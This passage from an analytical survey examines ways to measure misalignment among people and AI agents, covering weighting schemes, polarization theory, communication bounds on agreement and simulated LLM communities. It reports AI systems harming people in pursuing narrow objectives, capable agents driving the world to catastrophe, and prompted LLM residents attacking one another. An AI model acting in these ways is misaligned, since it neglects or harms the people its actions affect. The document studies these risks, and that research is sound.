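That construction works in ordinary Euclidean space, where each item has coordinates. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended the approach to any measure of distance. They link all items closer together than a set threshold and treat items with exactly the same links as a group of clones. In their simplest rule, every group gets the same total weight, split equally among its members. Because similarity is a matter of degree, they repeat this for a range of thresholds and average the results. Their main application is a news feed that an influence campaign floods with variants of one message. If all posts are equally likely to appear, the campaign's share of the feed approaches 100% as it adds variants. The new weights cap that share at a level that doesn't depend on the number of variants.

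If the two versions of the collision area share one weight, the car's average returns to 0.21. But Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user. An analyst who treats all three kinds of collision as clones and the other five areas as distinct gets 0.15. Grouping the other five together as well gives 0.25. These weights don't prevent dilution either, since eight areas of agreement that differ from one another are not clones.

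The same method could limit the influence of copied agents, such as the forum's 900 identical moderators, if the distance between agents reflected who runs them. If the distance reflected only their goals, the method would also merge human members who agree with one another.

### When one party doesn't care

Suppose a person and an AI system have mutually exclusive goals in the area that the person cares about most. The person's weight is 1 and the AI's is 0.01. Their pairwise score is √0.01, or 0.1. If the AI's weight is 0, the score is 0, the same as for complete agreement. Other ways of combining two weights give very different results:

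| Weights of the two parties | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

One reason Kierans and colleagues give for using the geometric mean is only half true, because it reacts less than the arithmetic mean to an unusually high weight but far more to an unusually low one. If there are two weights and the other is 1, lowering the AI's weight from 0.01 to 0 reduces the geometric mean by 0.1 and the arithmetic mean by 0.005.

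The geometric mean suits disputes in which the party who cares less will give way, as happens in many disputes between people. If a man cares intensely about the colour of his neighbour's front door and the neighbour doesn't mind, the neighbour will probably let him choose. The arithmetic mean would give a conflict of 0.5 where there is hardly any. But an AI system that runs a warehouse and is indifferent to noise won't turn the machines down at night unless something makes it take the neighbours into account.

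Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why indifference can be harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that all draw on limited resources, and a robot pursues an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute further, put the freed resources into an attribute it does pursue, and score higher on its objective.

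Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement quality in its objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. Total value to the designers rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes they include. In the population model, this system has no goal for community well-being, or a goal with a weight of 0, so its conflict score in that area stays at 0 throughout.

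Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable and gains in other attributes may outweigh the loss. To show that the person ends up worse off, they need further conditions, including that the attribute missing from the score can fall far enough. The result also depends on the attributes competing for resources. A chess program's score leaves out its user's marriage, but the program does the marriage no harm because winning at chess doesn't take resources from it.

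The harm a misaligned agent does also depends on its capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent that acts without any information with one that understands the world and maximizes an objective unrelated to what its designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would do everything it could to achieve it, and may leave the world unrecognizable. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

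This agent's objective is unrelated to its designer's preferences, not opposed to them, which is roughly what a weight near 0 represents. The theorem concerns extremely capable agents, and a supermarket's recommender is not one. But the population model has no variable for capability, so a score of 0.1 could describe either a harmless system that ignores somebody's concerns or a dangerous one.

For conflicts between people and AI systems, the score could instead use only the person's weight, which gives 1.0 in the example above. That would measure what the person stands to lose, but it would also count every strong wish in full, including the wish to control the colour of a neighbour's door.

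### Room for trade

Agents who weight issues differently can trade, and this justifies the geometric mean better than the idea that one side gives way. Suppose two agents completely disagree about two issues. If all four weights are 0.5, the overall score is 0.5. If one agent's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.3. The arithmetic mean gives 0.5 in both cases, but the agents are better off in the second, because each can have its way on the issue it cares about more and give up the other.

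Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which one negotiator is a trained language model. Two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The trained agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. If the trained agent takes the books and its partner takes the hat, neither gives up anything it values, and only the balls remain in dispute. Dividing each agent's total value for each type of item by 10 gives the weights, which produce conflict scores of 0 for the books, 0 for the hat and 0.4 for the balls. In this example, 0 is the right score for the books and the hat because only one agent values each.

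*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) describes the general rule for divisible issues. Each side first concedes the issue on which its own weight is lowest relative to the other side's, then the next lowest, until it has conceded enough. When the parties negotiate all issues as a package, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

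Some measures of conflict account for the possibility of trade directly. Research on automated negotiation uses "opposition", which *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) defines as the smallest distance between any possible outcome and the point where both parties are completely satisfied. With all weights at 0.5, the two agents do best by taking one issue each, which leaves both half satisfied and gives an opposition of 0.71. With the reversed weights, both can be 90% satisfied, and the opposition is 0.14. The geometric mean also falls, but only from 0.5 to 0.3. The drawback of opposition is that the analyst must know every outcome the parties could agree on.

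The defence fails when the parties have nothing to trade. Room for trade depends on each party's priorities among the issues, whereas the score depends on the absolute size of the weights. Suppose a person gives both disputed issues a weight of 0.5 and an AI system gives both 0.005. Neither party has a less important issue to concede, so no trade can help them. The overall score is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be if the AI cared as much as the person does. It is low only because the AI cares little about either issue. Trade is also impossible when only one issue is disputed.

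It also fails when nobody makes the deal. The car and the pedestrian have quite different priorities, and in principle the car could keep its speed on empty roads in return for extra caution near people, but they have only about a second to arrange this. An AI system that ignores a person's concern may never negotiate at all, and a collision can't be divided between the two sides the way six items can be divided between two negotiators.

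Finally, a trade between two parties can hurt others. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that legislators who trade votes improve their own positions but may leave those who don't take part worse off. Casella and Macé (2021), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, reviewed later research and found that trading or selling votes is typically inefficient. Procedures that let voters move their own votes from one decision to another, instead of trading with each other, gave more encouraging results. So a low average between two agents in a large population may mean that they can easily reach an agreement that hurts everyone else.

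### An AI that sides with every majority

Averages can mislead even when all the weights are equal. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. We can imagine an AI system that takes the majority's side on each issue.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on which the AI disagrees |
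|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

On each issue, three of the five voters want "yes", so the AI answers "yes" to all three. It disagrees with voters 1, 2 and 3 on two of the three issues. An AI that always sided with the minority would beat it in a vote by three to two. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976.

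With all weights at 1, the average conflict between the AI and the voters is 0.4 in each area and 0.4 overall. No other set of answers gives a lower average, because the AI sides with the majority on every issue. The three area scores therefore show no problem. It appears only when each voter's pairwise scores with the AI are averaged over the areas, which gives 0.67 for three voters and 0 for the other two.

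It is debatable whether this AI is badly aligned. It agrees with the average voter on 60% of issues, and an AI that gave the opposite answers would agree on only 40%. But a small change would satisfy far more people. If the AI answered "yes, yes, no", it would agree with voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 on two issues each and disagree on most issues only with voter 3. The number of people it mostly opposes would fall from three to one. A developer who minimizes average conflict would reject this change, because it raises the average slightly, from 0.40 to 0.47.

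Baharav and colleagues prove that if all voters share one set of weights, there is always a package like "yes, yes, no" that agrees with the majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents. This is not guaranteed if voters have their own weights, as agents do in the population model.

Suppose 21 people face two issues and all want "yes" on issue 2. On issue 1, ten want "yes" and give it 0.9 of their weight, while eleven want "no" and give it 0.6 of theirs. By total weight, "yes" wins on issue 1 by 9.0 to 6.6. An AI with a weight of 1 on both issues also gets a lower misalignment score if it answers "yes", but eleven of the 21 people disagree with that AI on most of what they care about. Any package that a majority supports must include "no" on issue 1, which carries 74% of the average weight. Baharav and colleagues show that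 with two sets of weights this share can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Whether the ten people with stronger preferences should prevail over the eleven with milder ones is a question of values, and using the geometric mean settles it without discussion.

Baharav and colleagues extended a 1983 rule by Carl Wagner and proved that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters, with each issue weighted by its importance to the voters. This is because, if more voters oppose a package than support it, fewer than half support it. Even if these supporters agree with it completely, and everyone else agrees with it on half of their weight, average agreement stays below 75%. In the five-voter example it is only 60%. The same reasoning applies to any position an AI might take. If each person's weights sum to 1, and the average conflict between people and the AI, calculated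 using only the people's weights, is 0.25 or less, then the AI cannot have more people mostly against it than mostly for it. It may still be completely opposed to a quarter of them.

### Other ways to combine areas

The CARLA rules that the car's weights come from multiply the score by a coefficient for each infraction, rather than averaging over kinds of infraction. A category without infractions leaves the score unchanged, so a car that hits one pedestrian and otherwise drives perfectly gets half the full score, however many other rules it has obeyed. The same method applied to misalignment gives a combined score of 1 minus the product of (1 − pairwise score) over all areas, which is 0.90 for the car and the pedestrian.

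CARLA found that multiplying penalties let competitors score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route, because each further infraction cut the whole score. Suppose a car would hit four pedestrians at even intervals along a route. Finishing the route gives 100 × 0.5⁴, or about 6 points, and stopping halfway gives 50 × 0.5², or about 12. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* therefore divide the percentage of the route completed by 1 plus the sum of the penalties. A single collision with a pedestrian still halves the score, but the same car now gets 20 points for finishing and about 17 for stopping halfway. In a misalignment score, multiplication also makes a long list of mild conflicts look alarming. Eight areas at 0.1 each would give a combined score of 0.57.

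The quadratic mean is a milder change. It squares the scores, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large conflicts count for more. With it, the car and the pedestrian score 0.29 instead of 0.21. The maximum is a bigger change, since it counts only the worst area, which scores 0.70.

| Method | Original eight areas | With eight more areas of full agreement | With the collision area listed twice |
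|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Average with clone-robust weights | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Multiplication | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The quadratic mean reduces dilution without preventing it, doesn't correct for duplicates, and is harder to explain to people who have to act on the score. Neither dilution nor duplicates affect the maximum. However, it can't distinguish a car that conflicts with pedestrians in one area from one that conflicts with them in eight, and a single bad estimate can determine the result. It also has to be taken over pairs or groups of agents rather than the whole population. In the evenly mixed population of 1,000, the highest area score is only 0.35 because it also counts all the cars that agree with each other.

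Another option is to set a limit for each area, as formal agreement thresholds do. If the limit were 0.3 for every kind of collision, the car would pass on vehicles and static objects but fail on pedestrians, and even perfect behaviour at stop signs would not make up for that. This suits areas where one failure is unacceptable. But somebody has to choose the limits, and a pass-or-fail result hides partial progress. If the developer lowered the pedestrian score from 0.70 to 0.35, the car would still fail and the result would not show the improvement.

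The full table of areas loses the least information, but it is long. A population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, so eight areas give almost four million pairwise scores. Grouping the agents reduces this to a readable size. For cars and pedestrians, one column of eight numbers is enough, and for the five voters, one row per person would show the paradox that the area scores hide. A table doesn't rank one system above another, so a regulator or buyer choosing between two cars still has to decide how much safety at stop signs would justify somewhat more conflict over collisions. With the overall score, whoever chose the list of areas has already partly made that decision.

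## Other formal measures: polarization and agreement thresholds

Every method so far starts from the conflict between two agents, but two other theories start from different questions. Economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray ask how hard rival groups will fight, which depends on how many allies each person has as well as how many opponents. Computer scientist Aran Nayebi asks how much agents would have to communicate to agree on every issue.

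### Counting allies as well as opponents

Esteban and Ray (2011), in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, use an index of polarization that they introduced in 1994. If group i makes up a share nᵢ of the population, and δᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, then

P = sum of nᵢ² nⱼ δᵢⱼ over all i and j

Rao's Q, which is almost the area score, has nᵢnⱼ where P has nᵢ²nⱼ. The extra factor of nᵢ reflects an assumption that people identify with their own group, and more strongly when the group is larger. If all distances are 1, P is the chance that, of three people drawn at random, the first two belong to the same group and the third to another. Fractionalization is the chance that two people drawn at random belong to different groups.

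With k equal groups, fractionalization is 1 − 1/k, and polarization is that number divided by k:

| Number of equal groups | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

In the population with ten groups, almost any two people are opponents, but nobody has many allies. Esteban and Ray quote Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, who thought a society with few groups was in more danger because its divisions run all the way through it and the government can hardly placate one side without antagonizing another.

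When there are only two groups, as with a yes-or-no question such as the British referendum, P is always half of Q, so the two measures rank populations in the same order.

With more groups, polarization can distinguish populations that the area score can't. In a large population, two equal camps with mutually exclusive goals have an average conflict of 0.5. Ten equal camps also average about 0.5 if the goals of every pair of camps conflict at about 0.56. Polarization is 0.25 in the first population and 0.05 in the second.

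The exponent of 2 is the highest in a family of indices, with exponents from 1.25 to 2, that Esteban and Ray had derived in an earlier paper with Jean-Yves Duclos. They needed one more axiom to choose among these indices. Suppose 50 of a town's 100 residents want a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, 48 want 40 and two want 20. If the two switch to 40, leaving two camps of 50, the axiom requires that polarization not fall. The two were too few to cause much tension on their own, and they are still just as far from the camp that wants 30.

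With conflict values of 0.5 between neighbouring limits and 1 between 20 and 40, Q falls from 0.27 to 0.25, because nobody is left at 20 to disagree with the people at 40. Polarization stays at 0.125 with an exponent of 2, but would fall with any lower exponent in the range.

### How hard groups fight

Esteban and Ray's 2011 paper derives the index from a model in which people choose how much to spend on a conflict, because an axiom about tension doesn't show that groups behave as it assumes.

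Several groups compete for control of a budget. A fraction λ of it pays for public goods, which reach everyone no matter which group wins, though each group prefers a different mix. The winning group divides the rest among its members. λ would be near 1 in a fight over which religion the state should support and near 0 in a fight over oil revenue. The distance δᵢⱼ is what a member of group i loses when group j, rather than group i, chooses the public goods.

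Each person decides how much to contribute, at a cost that rises ever more steeply. A group's chance of winning equals its share of all the resources spent, and the level of conflict is the total spent. A second parameter, α, measures cohesion. At 0, people care only about their own payoff, and at 1 they act for their whole group. Esteban and Ray prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, a set of contributions that nobody would want to change alone. Conflict in that equilibrium is approximately

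ρc′(ρ) = λ[αP + (1 − α)G/N] + (1 − λ)[αF + (1 − α)(m − 1)/N]

Here ρ is spending per person and c′(ρ) is the cost of spending slightly more, so the left side rises with conflict. F is fractionalization, N is the number of people and m is the number of groups. G is the sum of nᵢnⱼδᵢⱼ, which is the same formula as Rao's Q. Esteban and Ray call it the Gini index, after the measure of income inequality.

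The group shares explain why polarization goes with public goods and fractionalization with private prizes. In a cohesive group, each member considers what victory would bring to all the others, so a member's stake grows with the group's share nᵢ. For public goods, this turns nᵢnⱼδᵢⱼ into nᵢ²nⱼδᵢⱼ, which gives polarization. The winners of a private prize, such as oil revenue, have to share it, so each member's part is proportional to 1/nᵢ, which cancels the extra nᵢ. Distance also drops out, because a losing group gets none of the prize, whoever wins. This leaves nᵢnⱼ, which gives fractionalization.

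People who act only for themselves don't multiply the stake by the size of their group, so their behaviour produces G. They contribute very little in a large population because one person can hardly affect the outcome. Even with 50 people, the coefficient on G is only 0.008 if λ is 0.8 and α is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for polarization and 0.1 for fractionalization.

Whether ten equal groups fight harder than two therefore depends on the prize. In a large population with all distances at 1, ten groups fight harder if λ is below about 0.71, and two do if it is above.

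The formula is exact for equal groups at equal distances. Otherwise it is usually an approximation, because it assumes that all groups spend the same amount per person. In the model, small groups fight harder for a private prize, because they would share it among fewer people, and less hard for public goods. Esteban and Ray checked the approximation on many randomly generated societies with five groups and equal distances. Its correlation with the model's exact result was 0.99 for λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, 0.97 for λ = 0.8, and 0.88 for λ = 1. These simulations don't test whether real groups behave like those in the model.

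The model also assumes that the fight has already begun. Esteban and Ray warn against using it to explain why conflicts start, since the losses expected from a fight may deter both sides. A highly polarized population may therefore be at peace, which makes the theory harder to test on civil wars.

### Random pairs in the light of this theory

For a large population, the area score is F if every conflict is total and G if conflicts vary in degree. According to the theory, F predicts how hard cohesive groups will fight over something they can divide, such as money or computing power. G predicts almost nothing in a large population. If the dispute is over one rule for everybody, such as whether a forum allows political posts, polarization is the better predictor. An analyst can calculate polarization from the same goals and conflict values as the area score.

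This matters only if the analyst wants to know how hard organized groups will fight. Pedestrians and cars don't organize into opposing groups, and most shoppers who regret an impulse purchase don't organize either.

Polarization also doesn't solve the problem of copies. When the forum's operator adds 900 copies of a moderator that wants to close the forum, polarization falls from 0.25 to 0.09, although every member now has a new and powerful opponent. The model's basic version also treats all groups as equally cohesive, which is doubtful here because copies of one program may find it much easier to act together than 100 people do.

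The model has something to add about weights, too. Suppose two groups fight over public goods, the population is large, and the cost of contributing rises with the square of the contribution. Solving the equilibrium condition for this case gives

ρ² = α n₁n₂ √(δ₁₂ × δ₂₁)

The square root is a geometric mean, which Kierans and colleagues also use to combine two agents' weights. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and in defeat a member of one group would lose 1 while a member of the other would lose 0.01. Then ρ² is a tenth of what it would be if both stood to lose 1, because the second group hardly fights. The first group has a 91% chance of winning.

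So a low score is accurate where effort decides the outcome, and it is good news for the side that cares. It would be misleading for the neighbours of the noisy warehouse, because the AI system already controls the machines and doesn't have to fight anyone for control.

Polarization itself is a poor guide in such a one-sided dispute. In the example, the approximate formula gives 0.126α for ρ², five times the exact value of 0.025α. Esteban and Ray checked the formula's accuracy only for cases where each side loses as much as the other.

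Finally, the analyst has to decide what the groups are. Esteban and Ray acknowledge that their theory provides no way to do this. AI systems could be grouped by goal, by developer or by the user they work for, and each choice would give a different value for polarization.

### Agreement on every objective

Polarization and the area score are averages over a population. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) instead sets a standard that every pair of agents must meet on every issue.

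The standard is called ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement. There are N agents, both people and AI systems, and M objectives. An objective f assigns a value from 0 to 1 to each possible state of the world, such as how harmless a chatbot's answer is in a given situation. The agents don't know the true state. Each starts with its own beliefs, called a prior, and some private information, and from these it forms an expected value for each objective. The agents then exchange messages and revise their expectations. They agree if, for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j,

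Pr(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ

Eᵢ[fⱼ] is what agent i expects the value of objective j to be, given everything it knows. The tolerance εⱼ is the largest acceptable gap between two agents' expectations, and δⱼ limits how often the gap may exceed εⱼ.

For instance, a human rater and an AI system assess an answer for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, appropriate refusal and privacy. Their expectations differ by 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 on the first four objectives and by 0.34 on privacy. If the tolerance is 0.1, their average gap of 0.08 is within it, but they don't agree in Nayebi's sense because the privacy gap exceeds it. Adding 20 objectives on which they agree perfectly would cut the average gap to 0.016, but they still wouldn't agree in Nayebi's sense because the privacy gap would be unchanged.

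Each objective has its own ε and δ, so an analyst can set a stricter standard where more is at stake, for example a tolerance of 0.01 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. Like a weight, a stricter standard gives an objective more importance, but agreement on other objectives can't offset disagreement on that one.

Choosing δ requires care when there are many agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so five objectives give 225 separate conditions. If each condition may fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be very high. Nayebi's main algorithm keeps the overall chance of failure low by dividing the permitted failure rate among the pairs and objectives.

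### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi's main results concern how much the agents have to communicate, and they build on a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. The theorem applies to honest, rational agents who share a prior and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. If all the agents know each other's opinions on a question, all know that they all know them, and so on, their opinions must be equal.

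Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents with a common prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree on one question, however much each of them knows. He also proved that in some cases any method needs at least about log(1/ε) bits. Before finding these results, he had suspected that agreement might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people disagree.

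Nayebi generalizes this to many agents and objectives, and drops the common prior. The general lower bound is that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound.

The proof is in the first version of the paper, Nayebi (2025). Suppose two agents each hold a private number and want to estimate the sum to within ε. Each has to learn the other's number to roughly that precision, which takes about log(1/ε) bits, or seven bits if ε is 0.01. The proof counts about this many bits for every pair of agents on every objective and adds them up. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and M objectives, which gives the formula.

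Adding over pairs is questionable because it assumes that no message serves several pairs at once. If the objective is the sum of everyone's private numbers, one agent can collect them and send back the total. That takes 198 messages for 100 agents, although they form 4,950 pairs. The growth with M is better supported than the growth with N², since what agents learn about one objective may not help with another. People also often need AI systems to agree with them but don't need the systems to agree with each other. With one person and 99 AI systems, only 99 pairs include the person.

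Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on. The bound supports this only if the full set is enormous. With five objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, roughly the amount of data in a short paragraph of text. With 1,000 objectives, 1,000 agents and the same ε, it gives 6.6 billion bits, or 6.6 million yes-or-no answers from each agent. The formula omits a constant factor, so these numbers are only a rough guide to scale. Nayebi's extreme case has a separate objective for each state of the world, and the number of states can be exponentially large. The theorem doesn't address whether human values are anything like that, which is an empirical question.

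The published paper also proves that the agents can always reach agreement. If D is the largest number of states for any objective, they need at most on the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages

The agents work through the objectives one at a time. For each one, they announce their expectations until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, which takes about N²D messages. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's method.

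The two bounds are far apart. With five objectives, ten agents, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the lower bound is under 2,000 bits, while the second term of the upper bound exceeds ten trillion messages. For a narrower class of methods, in which a single bit can change beliefs only by a limited factor, Nayebi raises the lower bound to MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)], where ν measures the distance between the priors. This is closer to the first term of the upper bound, and it means that agents with different priors may have to communicate more for every additional state of the world.

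All of this assumes unlimited computing power. For agents that must estimate expectations by sampling, Nayebi gives an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances of 0.5, imitating ideal reasoners convincingly could take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is an upper bound for this algorithm, and a better algorithm may exist.

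A simpler result, and a more useful one in practice, is that two agents whose beliefs differ only about a very rare event will probably not notice until they have drawn enough samples to include it. For an event with a probability of one in a million, this takes about a million samples. Nayebi therefore advises testing the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering all situations evenly. The same advice applies to anyone who estimates a misalignment score from a random sample of ordinary cases.

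### Agreement without common interests

In Nayebi's framework, agents can disagree because they know different things or started from different beliefs, but not because they want different things. The 2025 version describes them as "motivated to cooperate", and in a June 2026 talk with the same title as the published paper, Nayebi describes the ideal case as rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power.

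Two chess players may both put the chance that White wins at 50%. They agree on that objective, with a gap of 0, even though their goals are mutually exclusive. Similarly, the shopper and the recommender system might make the same prediction about whether the shopper will regret buying holiday decorations. The recommender would still gain from the sale, however much more they communicated.

Some disputes about values do fit the framework. Two doctors who both want what is best for a patient may disagree about which treatment that is. Sharing what they know could lead them to agree, but they might still agree on the wrong one. Aaronson notes that his results don't depend on whether the agents' shared estimate matches reality, and that two agents who ignored all their evidence and guessed 1/2 would agree at once.

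The assumption of rationality is also very strong. In an example of Aaronson's, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, but few people change their minds so readily.

Nayebi defends these assumptions by arguing that they make the lower bound more worrying. If agreement is hard for ideal agents who cooperate, it should be at least as hard for agents who reason badly, misunderstand each other or lie. This is a good argument for agents who are trying to agree, but a retailer and a customer with opposed interests may instead stop talking and leave the conflict as it is, or settle on a price that neither considers right.

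## Simulations and experiments with populations of agents

Simulations can test whether a misalignment score behaves as its designers intended, and whether it is related to what happens to a population. Kierans and colleagues tested the first question. Several experiments with groups of language models are relevant to the second, although they were not designed to test the score.

### Five simulations of the score

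Kierans and colleagues wrote a program that creates an abstract world with a chosen number of areas, goals and agents, and calculates its overall misalignment score. They left out agents without a goal. Each point on their graphs represents 100 runs with random choices, except in the fourth experiment, where they set the distribution of goals directly.

| What they varied | What they held fixed | Result |
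|---|---|---|
| Number of areas | Three goals per area, full conflict, weights of 1 | The score settles at about 0.67 for any number of areas |
| Number of goals | Four areas, full conflict, weights of 1 | The score rises with the number of goals k, toward (k − 1)/k |
| Weight of one group in one area | Full conflict, one to four areas, two or four goals | The score falls as the group cares less, but by a smaller amount when there are more areas |
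| Share of agents with one goal | 1,000 agents, one area, full conflict, weights of 1 | The score is highest when all goals are equally common |
| Conflict values | 120 agents, random weights from 0.25 to 0.75 | The score depends on the average conflict across areas |

All of these results follow from the formula. In the first experiment, scores varied widely in small populations and much less in large ones, because adding agents reduces the chance variation without changing the expected score. With one area, the standard deviation is 0.47 for two agents, 0.07 for ten and 0.007 for 100. Kierans and colleagues conclude that misalignment in complex systems becomes more predictable as the number of agents grows. That is true here because each agent picks its goal independently and at random.

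The third experiment contains a small overstatement. Kierans and colleagues write that reducing one group's weight to 0 effectively eliminates misalignment in that area. This is correct for two goals. With four goals and equal groups, the other three groups still conflict with one another, so the area score falls only from 0.75 to 0.375. (The text gives the number of agents as 1,000 and the figure caption as 100, but this makes almost no difference.)

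In the fifth experiment, worlds with the same average conflict had similar scores, no matter how the conflict was spread across the areas. The researchers consider this a strength because the score captures the aggregate effect, but the same averaging hid the danger to the pedestrian in the car case.

These simulations are a useful check on the program and make the formula easier to understand. They can't show whether a high score is bad for anyone, because the agents never act. The agents only hold goals, and the program counts conflicts between those goals. Kierans and colleagues suggest that future work apply the model to existing simulations in which agents act.

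### A community with scarce resources

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated community called CIVA with 25 residents, each run by GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Every day the residents exchange messages and choose one of three factories to work in, and the workers at each factory share its output equally. A resident starts with about eight units of resources, needs about one a day, and dies when they run out. Residents can also give resources away, spend them to create a new resident, propose merging two factories, or attack each other. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

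Resources are scarce because a factory with few workers is inefficient. If 25 residents spread evenly over the three factories, they produce about 17 units a day but need about 25. A single merged factory employing all 25 would produce almost 25 units, so the community does much better if its members can coordinate.

The main outcome measure, which Zhang and colleagues call nAUP, is the average daily population divided by the starting population. A community that starts with 25 residents and averages 20 over the run has an nAUP of 0.8. The figure can exceed 1 because residents can create new ones.

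The researchers changed residents' values by adding a few sentences to their prompts. They used the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, and had GPT-4o write one prompt to strengthen each value and another to remove it. At first they gave every resident the same prompt and ran each condition three times.

Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, while strengthening either one kept it stable. Strengthening power or stimulation (a taste for novelty and risk) kept the population low. Conformity made hardly any difference. Surprisingly, communities that rejected tradition grew quickly before levelling off, while those that emphasized it stayed smaller, apparently because residents were slow to accept newcomers.

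Removing benevolence was a much bigger change than strengthening it. On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored about 5.5 for benevolence without any prompt, 5.9 with the prompt that strengthened it, and 1.2 with the prompt that removed it.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the prevalence of benevolence, tradition and power by prompting 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of residents and leaving the rest unchanged. The outcome often changed abruptly. In the main text, they report sharp changes near 25% when they removed benevolence and near 75% when they strengthened power.

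These percentages are rough. An appendix places the breaks for benevolence and tradition near 50%, and reports that when power was strengthened, the outcome was already approaching zero at about 50%. This part of the study used only 15 residents and three runs per level. If each resident has a 25% chance of receiving the prompt, one run might have two such residents and another six. With only five levels, it is also hard to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep slope.

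The general pattern is better supported than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with Mistral's mistral-medium-2505 and found similar trends, including abrupt changes, but they warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model. In a check with 100 residents, the population again grew with benevolence and declined without it. Both models are now old, and the community is deliberately harsh, so cooperation matters more than it would in a rich one.

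### Could a pairwise score have predicted the collapse?

The misalignment score depends on what counts as a goal. If residents who share a value count as having the same goal, a community where everyone rejects benevolence scores 0, even though it collapses. The score would also be about 0.38 whether 25% or 75% of residents held one of two opposed values, so it couldn't explain why a value does much more damage at 75% than at 25%.

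It works better to word the goals as states of the world, as with the two chess players. Two selfish residents who both want the same food are then in conflict, although they hold the same value. Suppose a share p of a large population has changed values. Let c₁₁ be the conflict between two changed residents, c₀₀ between two unchanged ones, and c₁₀ between one of each. Then

score = p²c₁₁ + 2p(1 − p)c₁₀ + (1 − p)²c₀₀

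This is a smooth curve with at most one peak or trough. When p rises by 25 percentage points, the score can change by at most 0.44. A smooth quantity can still predict an abrupt event if the threshold is known, as temperature predicts when water freezes, but the formula doesn't give a threshold.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each player either contributes to preventing a disaster or keeps one unit for itself. If at least half of the players contribute, everyone receives two units. With 64 players and 31 contributors, the group gets only the 33 units that the others kept. With 32 contributors, it gets 160 units, made up of 128 for avoiding the disaster and 32 that the others kept. If contributing and keeping are mutually exclusive goals, the area score is almost the same in both cases, at 0.507 with 31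 contributors and 0.508 with 32.

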